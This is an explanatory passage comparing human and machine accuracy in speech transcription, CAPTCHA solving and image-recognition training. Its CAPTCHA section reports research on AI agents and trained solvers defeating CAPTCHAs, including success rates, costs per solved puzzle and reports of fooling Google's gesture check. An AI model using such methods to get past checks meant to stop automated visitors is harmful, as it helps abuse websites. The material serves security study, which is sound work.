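The system did better than the workers on clearly read speech and worse on most accented or noisy speech. When the same speakers read the same sentences in quiet and in noisy places, the system and the workers were level in quiet, but real noise multiplied the workers' errors by about 3.4 and the system's by 6.5. This happened although the researchers had added noise to 40% of the training recordings. Someone who wants to make a recogniser fail can easily supply noise, and a test in a quiet room would not reveal this weakness.

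The tie on Indian accents is weak evidence that the machine matches human listeners, because most of the workers were based in the United States. People who hear Indian English every day would probably have made fewer errors.

Results in Mandarin, measured by wrong characters instead of words, also depended on who did the transcribing. On 250 short utterances, one person got 9.7% of characters wrong and the system 5.7%. On another 100, five people working together got 4.0% wrong and the system 3.7%. Groups also outperformed individuals in the tests on faces.

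More training data reduced the system's errors on both ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training speech | Error on ordinary speech | Error on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Amodei and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training data cuts errors by about 40%. The increase from 1,200 to 12,000 hours fits this estimate, while the previous tenfold increase cut errors by more than half. If the 40% rule continued to hold, 120,000 hours would lower the error rate on ordinary speech to about 5%. More data also reduced errors on noisy speech, but at every dataset size the system made at least 60% more errors on noisy speech than on ordinary speech.

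### Microsoft's claim and IBM's reply

Telephone conversation is harder to transcribe than read speech because people hesitate, correct themselves and slur their words. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for it, but Xiong and colleagues traced the figure to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. They then measured human accuracy on the recordings they used to test their own system.

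The recordings came from a test that NIST held in 2000. Its Switchboard part contains about two hours of calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic. The CallHome part contains 1.6 hours of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. Each part has a little over 21,000 words.

Microsoft already paid a company to transcribe dozens of hours of speech a week. The researchers added the test recordings to one week's work without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each segment and a second corrected the result. Like the machine, the transcribers heard short segments in isolation, so they couldn't use the rest of the conversation to work out an unclear name.

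*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's much more careful procedure. IBM used its own supplier, Appen, which knew about the experiment. Appen chose three transcribers for the quality of their past work and taught them the conventions used in the official transcripts. Each spent 12 to 14 minutes on every minute of speech and listened three or four times. A fourth, senior transcriber then checked all their work.

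| Who or what transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking, 2017 | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| The best of them after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Whether machines beat people on Switchboard depends on the transcriber. Before their transcripts were checked, one of IBM's three transcribers made more errors than Microsoft's system, and the other two made fewer. On CallHome, even the weakest of the three, unchecked, did clearly better than either company's system, and the best made about 900 fewer errors than Microsoft's. Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

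Much of the difference between the two human scores on CallHome comes from omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals who must work quickly may skip words they are unsure of. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) offer another explanation in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation. Both explanations may be right, and neither experiment separated the effects of time and context.

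Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on Microsoft's system, accept that IBM's experiment tested the limits of human accuracy more thoroughly. They meant their own figure to represent ordinary commercial transcription. They add that more transcribers, or transcribers who could discuss disagreements, would do better than IBM's did. Microsoft's claim is therefore reasonable if it means that a machine could replace a routine transcription service for calls like those in Switchboard, but it doesn't show that the machine could understand everything an attentive person could.

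The machine's score came from a combination of networks. Individually, their error rates on Switchboard ranged from 6.4% to 7.7%, and none matched Microsoft's transcribers.

Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training data, so a network could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this by looking at the four new speakers. The machine's error rate was higher for them, at 7.5% compared with 5.9%, but the human transcribers' error rate rose just as much, from 6.0% to 7.7%. The transcribers had no training on the other 36, so these four were probably harder to understand. With only four speakers, though, the check could easily have missed a modest advantage from training on a speaker's voice.

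In August 2017 Microsoft's system matched IBM's best human transcriber on Switchboard. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported an error rate of 5.1%, using a larger vocabulary and a language model that took account of the preceding conversation. They left CallHome, where the human lead had been largest, for future work.

### How "uh" and "uh-huh" affect the score

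When the human and machine scores are so close, the rules for scoring hesitations can determine which is ahead. NIST's rules make "uh" and "um" optional, so omitting them is not an error. Microsoft's program deleted all of them before scoring, since keeping them could only add errors. But a human transcriber who wrote "hmm" for a hesitation made an error, because the rules treat "hmm" as a different word. This was the most common substitution by Microsoft's transcribers on Switchboard, and its 12 occurrences equal more than half of the machine's lead.

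Similarly, the machine's most common mistake was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the speaker had only hesitated. It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, compared with four and five times for the human transcribers. Counting the 29 Switchboard cases as correct would have more than doubled the machine's lead over the transcribers on that test.

The researchers also adjusted the human transcripts to fit the official spelling and conventions. Stolcke and Droppo admit that they did this partly by trial and error, and call it "cheating" in favour of the people. With both sides adjusted this way, a difference of 0.1 percentage points means little.

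Even careful transcribers disagree about the correct transcript. When the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes these recordings, had people transcribe similar calls very carefully, their transcripts differed by 4.1% to 4.5%. With quick transcription, the difference rose to 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) reports that 95% of the differences between very careful transcripts are "judgment calls" over contractions, hesitations and rapid or unclear speech. It also cites an early study in which people transcribing spoken digits had an error rate of only 0.1%. Much of the human error on Switchboard may therefore come from ambiguous speech and scoring conventions.

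### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

Machines and people mostly make similar mistakes, according to Stolcke and Droppo, who compared the 2016 system with Microsoft's transcribers. Both got short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "a" wrong most often, and they tended to have trouble with the same speakers. The correlation between human and machine error rates across speakers was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would mean the two rates rose and fell exactly together.

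Two CallHome speakers were exceptions. Each shared a telephone line with someone who did most of the talking. The machine, which was designed for one speaker per line, got 37.5% of one speaker's words wrong and 64.7% of the other's.

The other main difference was that machines confused "uh" with "uh-huh". People rarely make this mistake, probably because the sounds have opposite functions in conversation. "Uh" shows that the speaker wants to continue, and "uh-huh" invites the other person to continue. The training data may also have contributed, since most of it was transcribed quickly, and Xiong and colleagues found that these sounds were labelled inconsistently. The confusion accounts for only about 0.2 percentage points of the error rate, but it could matter a great deal if a bank's phone system asked a customer to approve a payment and recorded a hesitation as a yes.

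Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether people could tell which transcript a machine had produced. Visitors to a speech conference in 2017 saw the official transcript of an utterance beside a human and a machine version, with the errors highlighted, and had to pick out the human one. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. Most participants had some background in speech processing. Technical problems prevented the researchers from playing the recordings, so participants judged only the text and could not check whether an error was an understandable mishearing.

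These similarities hold for ordinary telephone calls. They are no evidence that a recording designed to mislead a machine would also mislead a person.

### Why Switchboard is no longer the measure

In *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech*, Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel (2020) reported a further record, a 5.0% word error rate on Switchboard, from a system that ran one second behind the speaker. They called this "super-human" because they put human error at about 5.5%. The system made one fewer error per thousand words than IBM's best human transcriber.

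In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021), Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury at IBM also reached an error rate of 5.0%, with only 300 hours of training speech. With 2,000 hours they set a further record, which they described as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". On CallHome, their 300-hour system still had an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 6.8% for the best human transcriber in 2017.

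Switchboard can no longer distinguish good systems from better ones, because the remaining errors are about as frequent as disagreements between careful transcribers. Its test set is also small, and researchers have used it so often that they may have fitted their systems to it. Saon and colleagues therefore tested IBM's 2017 system on four other sets of telephone calls, which researchers had hardly used for a decade. The system's error rate was 5.5% on Switchboard but between 7.1% and 8.3% on these sets. Careful transcribers had differed by 4.1% to 4.5% on calls from one of the four, where the system's error rate was 8.0%. This suggests that Switchboard made the system look closer to careful human transcribers than it was on similar calls.

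Researchers now compare systems on many kinds of recording. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems that by 27 March 2026 covered 86 models from 26 organisations on 12 datasets. The ranking has separate tests for English, for five other European languages and for long recordings, and it applies the same spelling and punctuation rules to every system. It also measures speed, as the length of a recording divided by the time taken to transcribe it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, the leaderboard's designers wanted to get beyond short English clips, on which scores had little room left to improve.

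Recent studies that also had people transcribe the recordings give mixed results. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared automatic transcripts of 600 clips from American religious radio with human ones and found an error rate of 5.14%. When a second person transcribed 100 of the clips, the two human versions differed by 2.57%. The study calls the gap modest, but the machine's rate is twice the human one. The exact ratio is uncertain because the samples differ in size.

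*Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) gave people and programs a harder task, identifying New Jersey licence plate numbers in damaged radio recordings. People did significantly better than Google's recogniser under every condition. A program based on OpenAI's Whisper recogniser beat people with one type of digital radio coding when the bursts of transmission errors were short. Licence plates are a useful test because, as with a passcode read out over the phone, the surrounding words offer little help in guessing a missing letter or digit.

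## CAPTCHAs, the tests meant to stop machines

A CAPTCHA protects a website only while programs fail a task that people pass. Researchers in face, object and speech recognition aimed for human-level accuracy, but a program that reaches that accuracy on a CAPTCHA's task can defeat the CAPTCHA. As programs learned to read distorted text, websites moved to picture puzzles, then to puzzles that take several steps, and increasingly to checks that involve no puzzle.

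### Security that depends on unsolved problems

*CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) proposed that websites protect themselves with problems that artificial intelligence had not yet solved. It defined a CAPTCHA as an automated test that people can pass and current programs can't. Any program that often passed the test would be useful for solving an open problem in AI.

They compared this with cryptography, where codes that depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers have led to better factoring methods. They hoped CAPTCHAs would lead to better AI in the same way. While an AI problem remained unsolved, websites could use it to tell people from programs. If someone solved it, the solution would be useful for other things, such as hiding secret messages in innocent-looking data.

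The definition of a CAPTCHA refers to current programs, so the protection is temporary. It ends when researchers improve image recognition enough for programs to pass the test, and a website can't prevent that the way it can keep a password secret.

A program can break a CAPTCHA with far below human accuracy. If it solves 5% of the puzzles and the website lets it keep trying, it gets through in 20 attempts on average, which takes little effort. The website therefore needs a test that stops programs nearly every time but rarely stops people.

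### Street numbers and distorted text

Goodfellow's claim about addresses and CAPTCHAs is based on work he did at Google in 2013. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues set out to read house numbers in street photographs so that Google could place buildings on its maps. Earlier systems usually found the number, split it into digits and recognised each digit in separate steps. The team trained one network to do all three.

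For each picture, the network gives a probability to every possible length, from no digits to five, with one more option for "more than five". It also gives a probability to each digit in each position. The probability of a whole number is the product:

P(s₁ … sₙ | image) = P(length n | image) × P(s₁ | image) × … × P(sₙ | image)

The researchers illustrate this with a door numbered 175. If the network assigns a probability of 90% to a length of three and to each correct digit, the answer 175 has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The edge of the door looks a little like another 1, so the network assigns 9% to a length of four and 20% to a final 1. The answer 1751 has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.09 × 0.2, or about 1.3%, so the program chooses 175.

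On a public collection of about 200,000 street numbers, the best network got every digit right in 96.03% of cases. The researchers put human operators' accuracy at 98%, though they report no separate test of people on these pictures.

The network reached 98% accuracy only by skipping the pictures where it gave its answer a low probability, which left 95.64% of the collection. It read 91% of the numbers correctly in a larger, harder Google collection from more than 12 countries, and reached 98% accuracy on the 89% of pictures it didn't skip. Skipping does little harm to a map, because Google has often photographed the same house several times. It also does little harm to a CAPTCHA solver if the website will offer another puzzle.

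The team then trained a similar network on reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, which ran on several hundred thousand websites. The network read distorted strings of up to eight characters and had to distinguish capitals from small letters. It learned from millions of puzzles in the hardest category and read 99.8% of 100,000 test puzzles correctly.

The result shows that distorted text no longer stopped programs. The researchers give no human score for these puzzles, however, so it doesn't support Chadha's later statement that programs solved CAPTCHAs more accurately than people. The conditions also favoured the network, because Google ran the service and could supply millions of puzzles. An outsider would have had to collect and label puzzles, or make imitations.

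Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the result did not weaken reCAPTCHA as a whole, because the service already combined many signals to judge whether a visitor was a person. They accepted that distorted text alone had become much less useful as a test. As Google employees, they had an interest in reassuring customers, but the service has since developed in the direction they described.

### Picture grids

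Many websites replaced text with grids of photographs and asked visitors to select, for example, every square containing a traffic light. This was a weak defence because object recognition was improving quickly. Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis used deep learning to attack such puzzles in *I Am Robot* (2016). *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), by Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, describes a solver for the picture tasks in that Google system.

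*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes specialised solvers like the 2024 one as effective but inflexible, because a new kind of puzzle requires a new design or new training. Researchers now consider the puzzles these solvers do cover to be solved. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of modern CAPTCHAs, leaves out distorted text and simple picture classification because even basic programs could solve them.

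### Puzzles that take several steps

Luo and colleagues' benchmark has 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as dragging a piece into a gap, clicking icons in a given order, counting dice or tracing a path. People solved 93.3% of them. The benchmark was also used to test nine AI agents, which are models that receive pictures of a web page and respond with clicks and keystrokes. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%, and the other eight solved between 5% and 25%.

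The gap between people and agents is large, but o3's score of 40% is imprecise. Eight of the nine agents' scores are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each agent had tried one puzzle of each of 20 types. In that case, o3 solved eight of 20 puzzles, and with different luck it could easily have solved six or ten.

Small error rates add up when a puzzle takes several steps. Luo and colleagues had people count the steps in each puzzle and found an average of about three. If success at each step is independent, an agent that gets each one right 74% of the time solves about 40% of three-step puzzles. To solve 93.3% of these puzzles, people would need to get each step right about 98% of the time.

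Part of the gap in 2025 came from how researchers used the models. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept three of the 2025 models and changed only the software that connects them to the browser. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 25.0% to 46.8% on the same benchmark, and the other two models made similar gains. The researchers ran each test only once. Exact counting, precise placement and clicking in a fixed order remained difficult.

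Training on CAPTCHAs raised scores much further. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that generates almost unlimited puzzles of seven types, with their answers. They used about 160,000 worked examples to train an openly available model, whose success rate on 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator rose from 39.3% to 84.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of those puzzles without this training.

The trained model did much worse on puzzles from other sources. Chen and colleagues tested it on 26 types of CAPTCHA from commercial providers that it had not been trained on. Its average success rate was 42.7%, compared with 31.3% for the original model. It solved every example of one type and none of another. On Google's picture grids, it improved from 36% to 74%. The 84.2% score therefore predicts performance well only on puzzles from the same generator, as the i.i.d. assumption would suggest.

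Another trained solver lost less accuracy when it moved from generated puzzles to real ones. For *CaptchaMind*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on 16,000 generated puzzles of eight types. It solved 82.9% of new generated puzzles and 71.0% of real ones. Fifty volunteers asked to tell the generated puzzles from screenshots of real ones were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. An attacker today may not need millions of puzzles from the website's owner, as Google's team had in 2013, because convincing imitations are easy to produce in bulk.

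### Checking the actions as well as the answer

In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in simulated web pages. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, where it scored 90.0% overall and 100% on distorted text. Clutter around the puzzle reduced its overall score to 79.2%. It solved 62% of harder versions of five puzzle types. A website can also record how a visitor solves a puzzle.

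The largest drop came when the page also required the recorded clicks and drags to be consistent with properly solving the puzzle. On the eight puzzle types with this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the checks, at 45.0%. In one type of puzzle, the solver restores a picture by swapping misplaced tiles. Opus solved 96.5% of these without the checks and none with them.

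Song and colleagues did not test people, so it isn't known how often the checks would reject a real visitor. Someone with a hand tremor might also move the pointer in an unusual way. The researchers had not trained the models to satisfy the checks, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training could help a great deal. But the agents had up to 20 minutes per puzzle, and a stricter time limit might stop more of them.

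For each test, the table lists the best program's score and the human score. A dash means that the main results include no human score.

| Puzzles | Best program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Whole street numbers, 2013 | 96.0% | about 98% |
| Hardest reCAPTCHA text, 2013 | 99.8% | – |
| Interactive puzzles of 20 types, 2025 | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| The same 20 types with new software, 2026 | 46.8% | 93.3% (from 2025) |
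| Generated puzzles of seven types, after training, 2026 | 84.2% | – |
| Generated puzzles of eight types, after training, 2026 | 82.9% | – |
| Ten types on clean pages, 2026 | 90.0% | – |
| Eight types with checks on actions, 2026 | 45.0% | – |

Of these tests of CAPTCHAs, only Luo and colleagues' has a human baseline. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles and colleagues, 2023) also tested people, using CAPTCHAs from live websites. The other studies report only how often programs get through, but a CAPTCHA that stops 55% of programs is useless if it also stops 55% of people.

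### Behaviour, devices and hand gestures

Google's reCAPTCHA is now part of a fraud-prevention platform that looks for automated or suspicious activity, according to Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures*. Depending on the risk, it can let a visitor proceed, ask for further proof or block the request, so many visitors may never see a puzzle.

Scoring visitors' behaviour gives attackers much less information to train on than a puzzle does, because the risk score is hidden. With a puzzle, attackers can see the task and usually learn at once whether an answer was right. However, honest visitors who behave unusually may not learn why the website blocked them.

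In 2026 Google also began requiring visitors' Android phones to have a particular version of Google Play Services, its background software for Android, according to Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026). This checks the phone rather than the person, but it could still hinder someone who wants to pose as thousands of visitors, if each supposed visitor needs an acceptable phone.

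That summer Google began testing a check in which visitors make hand gestures in front of a camera. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, the system analyses one or more videos of the hand and extracts the coordinates of 21 points on it. Google deletes the videos after the check and does not link them to the visitor's identity. Biometric Update describes the test as part of a wider trend towards using anatomy or behaviour to tell people from programs.

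People reported fooling the gesture check almost immediately. Tom's Hardware reported that testers had passed it without making the gesture themselves, and reproduced a social media post of 29 June 2026 that claimed the same. These reports show that the early version could fail, but not how often, and Google may have changed it since. Visitors who can't perform the gesture get a visual or audio puzzle instead, according to Android Authority. People without a camera or with limited use of their hands need this option, but it means the system can't be more secure than those puzzles.

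### Whether CAPTCHAs still deter by raising costs

A CAPTCHA that programs can solve may still be useful if solving it costs more than access is worth. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average. The o3 agent's run on Luo and colleagues' benchmark cost $66.40, which is 74 cents per solved puzzle if the run covered all 225 puzzles, or $8.30 if it covered only 20. Either price is too high for a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent from each fake account, but not for someone who makes $50 by reselling a concert ticket.

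The most accurate solver isn't necessarily the cheapest. An agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 solved half as many puzzles as one built on o3, but its run cost $7.30. If both agents tried the same number of puzzles, the DeepSeek agent's cost per solved puzzle was less than a quarter of the o3 agent's. A website that considered only the most accurate solver would underestimate the threat from cheaper programs.

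Sun and colleagues defend CAPTCHAs as one layer among several, to be combined with limits on the number of attempts, detection of automated behaviour and stricter checks for risky visitors. Without a limit on attempts, a program that solves 46.8% of puzzles gets through after about two tries. If the attacker also loses an account or a phone number with each failure, the same program becomes much more expensive to use.

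The case against CAPTCHAs is that they are getting cheaper to attack but still inconvenience honest visitors. Wang and colleagues' solver runs on a fairly small open model and needs no paid service. Chen and colleagues' best solver calls the model an average of 1.38 times for each puzzle it solves, compared with 2.23 for GPT-5.4. The human success rate is 93.3%, so 67 of every 1,000 honest visitors fail at their first attempt. Sun and colleagues warn that crowded pictures and tasks requiring precise movements can make a CAPTCHA harder for legitimate users as well as for programs. Tom's Hardware judged that the early form of the gesture check only added friction for ordinary users and did little to stop an attacker.

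The argument that CAPTCHAs deter abuse by making it more expensive is strongest when each attempt earns very little, or when nobody has yet trained a solver for the puzzle. It is weak when a single success is valuable, because even an expensive and unreliable solver is then worth running.

### Who moves first

This history fits Goodfellow's argument that the side that moves second, here the solver's developers, has the advantage. A network trained on millions of examples learned to read distorted text. On sliding puzzles of the kind that Chen and colleagues generate, training raised the success rate from 14% to 100%.

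A website can regain the advantage by changing the puzzle. Sun and colleagues advise rotating the programs that generate puzzles and retiring any type that agents have learned to solve. Chen and colleagues' solver had uneven results on unfamiliar puzzles, which suggests that this would work for a while. But every new puzzle must still be easy for people, and as programs improve, fewer tasks are easy for people but hard for programs.

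With a face lock the order is reversed, and the attacker adapts to a finished product. The maker can retrain the network against known attacks, but attackers can then design new ones for that particular defence, as researchers do. Unlike a CAPTCHA designer, an attacker at an unattended lock also doesn't have to keep the input recognisable to people.

A CAPTCHA solver can also tolerate far more mistakes than a face lock. A solver that fails six times in ten still gets in after two or three attempts on average, so 99.8% accuracy is far more than it needs. A face lock that judges 99.8% of strangers correctly lets in one in 500. A gang that could keep trying different faces would need about 500 attempts on average to get in, even without disguises or altered images.

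## Training experiments on what raised the accuracy

Between 2012 and 2015, recognition networks became deeper, learned from more data and ran on faster chips. Because these changes happened together, researchers can't tell from the rising scores alone which ones mattered, so they train networks that differ in only one respect and compare their errors. Depth, computing power, data and the training objective all helped, and researchers can forecast the effect of more data most reliably.

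### Depth and graphics processors

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, has eight layers with adjustable weights. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by its designers Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports how much several design features lowered the network's top-1 error.

| Feature | Reduction in top-1 error |
|---|---|
| Keeping a middle layer instead of removing it | about 2 points |
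| About twice as many filters, on two processors instead of one | 1.7 points |
| Scaling each filter's output relative to its neighbours' | 1.4 points |
| Randomly altering the colours of training images | over 1 point |
| Summarising overlapping patches instead of separate ones | 0.4 points |

The first result is good evidence that depth itself matters. Each layer that applies small filters across the image holds at most 1% of the network's weights, so removing one hardly shrinks the network. The extra errors must therefore come mainly from having one fewer step in the calculation.

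Graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many multiplications at once, made it practical to train a network as large as AlexNet. It was too big for one GPU's memory, so the researchers split it across two and trained it for five to six days. The second GPU probably raised accuracy by slightly more than the measured 1.7 points, because the one-GPU network used for comparison was more than half the size of the full one.

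A simpler rule inside each layer also sped up training. Earlier networks passed each result through a curve that flattens out for large values, where the gradient is close to zero and the weights barely change. AlexNet instead replaces negative results with zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with this rule reached 25% training error six times faster than one with the old curve. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it with the old curve would have taken about a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the old curve.

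On ImageNet's 2010 test, AlexNet's top-1 error was 37.5%, compared with 45.7% for the best earlier method. No single feature in the table accounts for most of that gap. The researchers measured each feature's effect in a large network that already worked, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the network's size, the GPUs that made that size possible, or the 1.2 million training images.

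### Residual connections

Beyond a certain point, adding layers made networks less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained two ordinary networks, one with 18 layers and one with 34. The 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.94% on ImageNet, and the 34-layer network had 28.54%.

The deeper network also made more errors on its training images, so overfitting did not cause its lower accuracy. In principle, it could have matched the shallower network by copying that network's layers and having the other 16 layers pass their input on unchanged. Training did not find a solution that good, even when the researchers ran it three times as long.

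Their remedy was to add a shortcut around every two layers, so that the output y of each pair is

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input to the pair of layers, and F(x) is what they calculate from it. If the best output is x unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero. The shortcuts contain no weights, so adding them doesn't change the network's size. With shortcuts, the error was 27.88% at 18 layers and 25.03% at 34 layers.

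The 18-layer networks with and without shortcuts were almost equally accurate, so the benefit of shortcuts was that they made deeper networks trainable. Why ordinary deep networks train so badly remained unclear. He and colleagues ruled out the usual explanation, that gradients shrink to nothing as they pass back through the layers, and guessed that training was just very slow. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found the same problem in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 without shortcuts and by 1.51 with them. Part of that difference may come from the step size, which had to be ten times smaller for the 44-layer network without shortcuts.

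Adding layers helped less as networks got deeper. Going from 101 to 152 layers increased the computation per image by about half but lowered the top-1 error only from 21.75% to 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, a 1,202-layer network got almost every training image right but had a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute the higher error to overfitting, since the network was probably too large for so few images.

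The improvement carried over to object detection. When the researchers replaced the older network in an existing detector with their 101-layer network and changed nothing else, the detector's average precision on COCO rose from 21.2% to 27.2%.

### How error falls as data grows

The developers of DeepFace and Deep Speech 2 found that the systems' errors fell steadily as they added training data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, looked for a general rule. They shuffled a large training set, cut it into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the network that did best with each subset. They tested every network on the same separate set of examples. The work took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

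In images and in speech, the error ε followed a power law in the number of training examples m:

ε(m) = α × m^β

The constant α depends on the task and the network. The exponent β is negative and determines how fast the error falls as the training data grows. If β is −0.3, ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.3), or about 0.5. A network with an error of 20% after training on one million examples would then have an error of about 10% with ten million examples and about 5% with 100 million.

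| Task and measure | Exponent β | Error left after a tenfold increase in data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-1 error | −0.309 | 49% | 9.4 times as much |
| ImageNet, top-5 error | −0.488 | 33% | 4.1 times as much |
| Speech, wrong characters | −0.299 | 50% | 10.2 times as much |

Deep Speech 2 and an attention-based network had the same speech exponent, although their designs differ greatly. Hestness and colleagues conclude that a better design lowers α but doesn't change the exponent β, so it removes the same share of errors at every data size. The benefit of a better design can therefore be expressed as an equivalent increase in training data. Shortcut connections cut the error of He and colleagues' 34-layer network from 28.54% to 25.03%. Under the ImageNet power law, achieving the same reduction through data alone would take about 50% more training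 images.

The law holds only over a limited range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks did little better than guessing. With enough data, the error should level off, because some labels are wrong and some inputs are ambiguous. Larger datasets also need larger networks. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The largest ImageNet subset had 800 images per category, so the researchers observed the law for images over only about a 30-fold increase in data, and forecasts far beyond that range are extrapolations.

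*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) estimated that speech recognition would need 33 times as much data to reach its target error rate. If the error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, that much data would remove about 65% of the errors. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) fitted a single formula containing both data size and network size to results from vision and language tasks. The formula predicted the errors of larger networks well.

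### Three hundred million photographs

Power laws describe the effect of adding more of the same data, but large collections from the web have different pictures and labels from the benchmark's. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a Google collection of 300 million photographs in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels, and about 20% were wrong.

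The researchers first trained a 101-layer residual network on the Google collection, which took two months on 50 GPUs, and then continued its training on ImageNet. This two-stage method is called pretraining and fine-tuning. The network reached a top-1 accuracy of 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% when trained on ImageNet alone. They also checked whether the Google collection contained the test pictures. More than 5,000 of the 50,000 had near-duplicates there, but excluding them changed the accuracy by only 0.1 points.

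Using 250 times as many photographs reduced errors by only about 8%. The ImageNet power law, if it held that far, would predict a reduction of more than 80%. The extra photographs had different categories and noisier labels, and the network went through them only four times. Adding a photograph from another source evidently improves accuracy much less than adding one of the kind in the test.

Pretraining helped more with object detection. Average precision on COCO rose from 34.3% to 36.7%, or to 37.4% when the researchers used ImageNet as well. A 152-layer network also gained more from the data than a 50-layer one, improving by 3 points compared with 1.87.

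Sun and colleagues also pretrained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of the photographs. Detection scores rose by about the same number of points at each step, which they describe as logarithmic growth. Hestness and colleagues find this conclusion curious, since under a power law each step would instead remove an equal share of the remaining errors. Four sizes are probably too few to tell the two patterns apart, but logarithmic growth can't continue forever because scores can't exceed 100%.

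Google later increased the collection to nearly 3 billion images. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) compared networks trained on the smaller and larger versions. Those trained on the larger version were better even before they had seen as many images as the smaller version contains. Up to that point, no network had seen the same image twice, so the advantage can't come from the number of different images seen. Greater variety or better labels must have contributed.

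These measurements date from 2017 to 2021, so they don't show whether the same power laws hold for the general-purpose vision and speech models of 2025 and 2026, which developers pretrain on broad collections of data and then apply to many tasks. The ImageNet result suggests that it depends on how closely the pretraining data resemble the test data.

### Margins between faces

Changing the training objective also improved face recognition. A network that learns to name the people in its training set can succeed even if it places two photographs of one person fairly far apart, as long as both are nearer to that person than to anyone else. That may be too loose for recognizing someone who wasn't in the training data. *FaceNet* addressed this by requiring a minimum gap, or margin, within each set of three photographs, but a collection of millions contains far too many such sets to use them all.

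Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, put the margin into the ordinary naming task. The last layer of the network stores one list of numbers for each training person, which serves as the centre of that person's photographs. The method scales every embedding and every centre to the same length, so that only the angles between them matter. If θ_y is the angle between a photograph and the right person's centre, and θ_j is its angle to the centre of another person j, the loss for that photograph is −log p, with

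p = e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) / [e^(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s cos θ_j)]

The sum covers all the other people. The scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, or about 29°. During training, the formula adds m to the angle between each photograph and the correct centre.

Suppose there are only two people, and a photograph lies 40° from the correct person's centre and 60° from the other's. Without the margin, p is almost 1 and the loss is almost zero, so training leaves the photograph where it is. The margin raises the 40° to about 69° in the formula, which is more than the 60° to the wrong centre. The loss is then about 8.7, and training pulls the photograph towards the correct centre until it is more than 29° closer to that centre than to the other.

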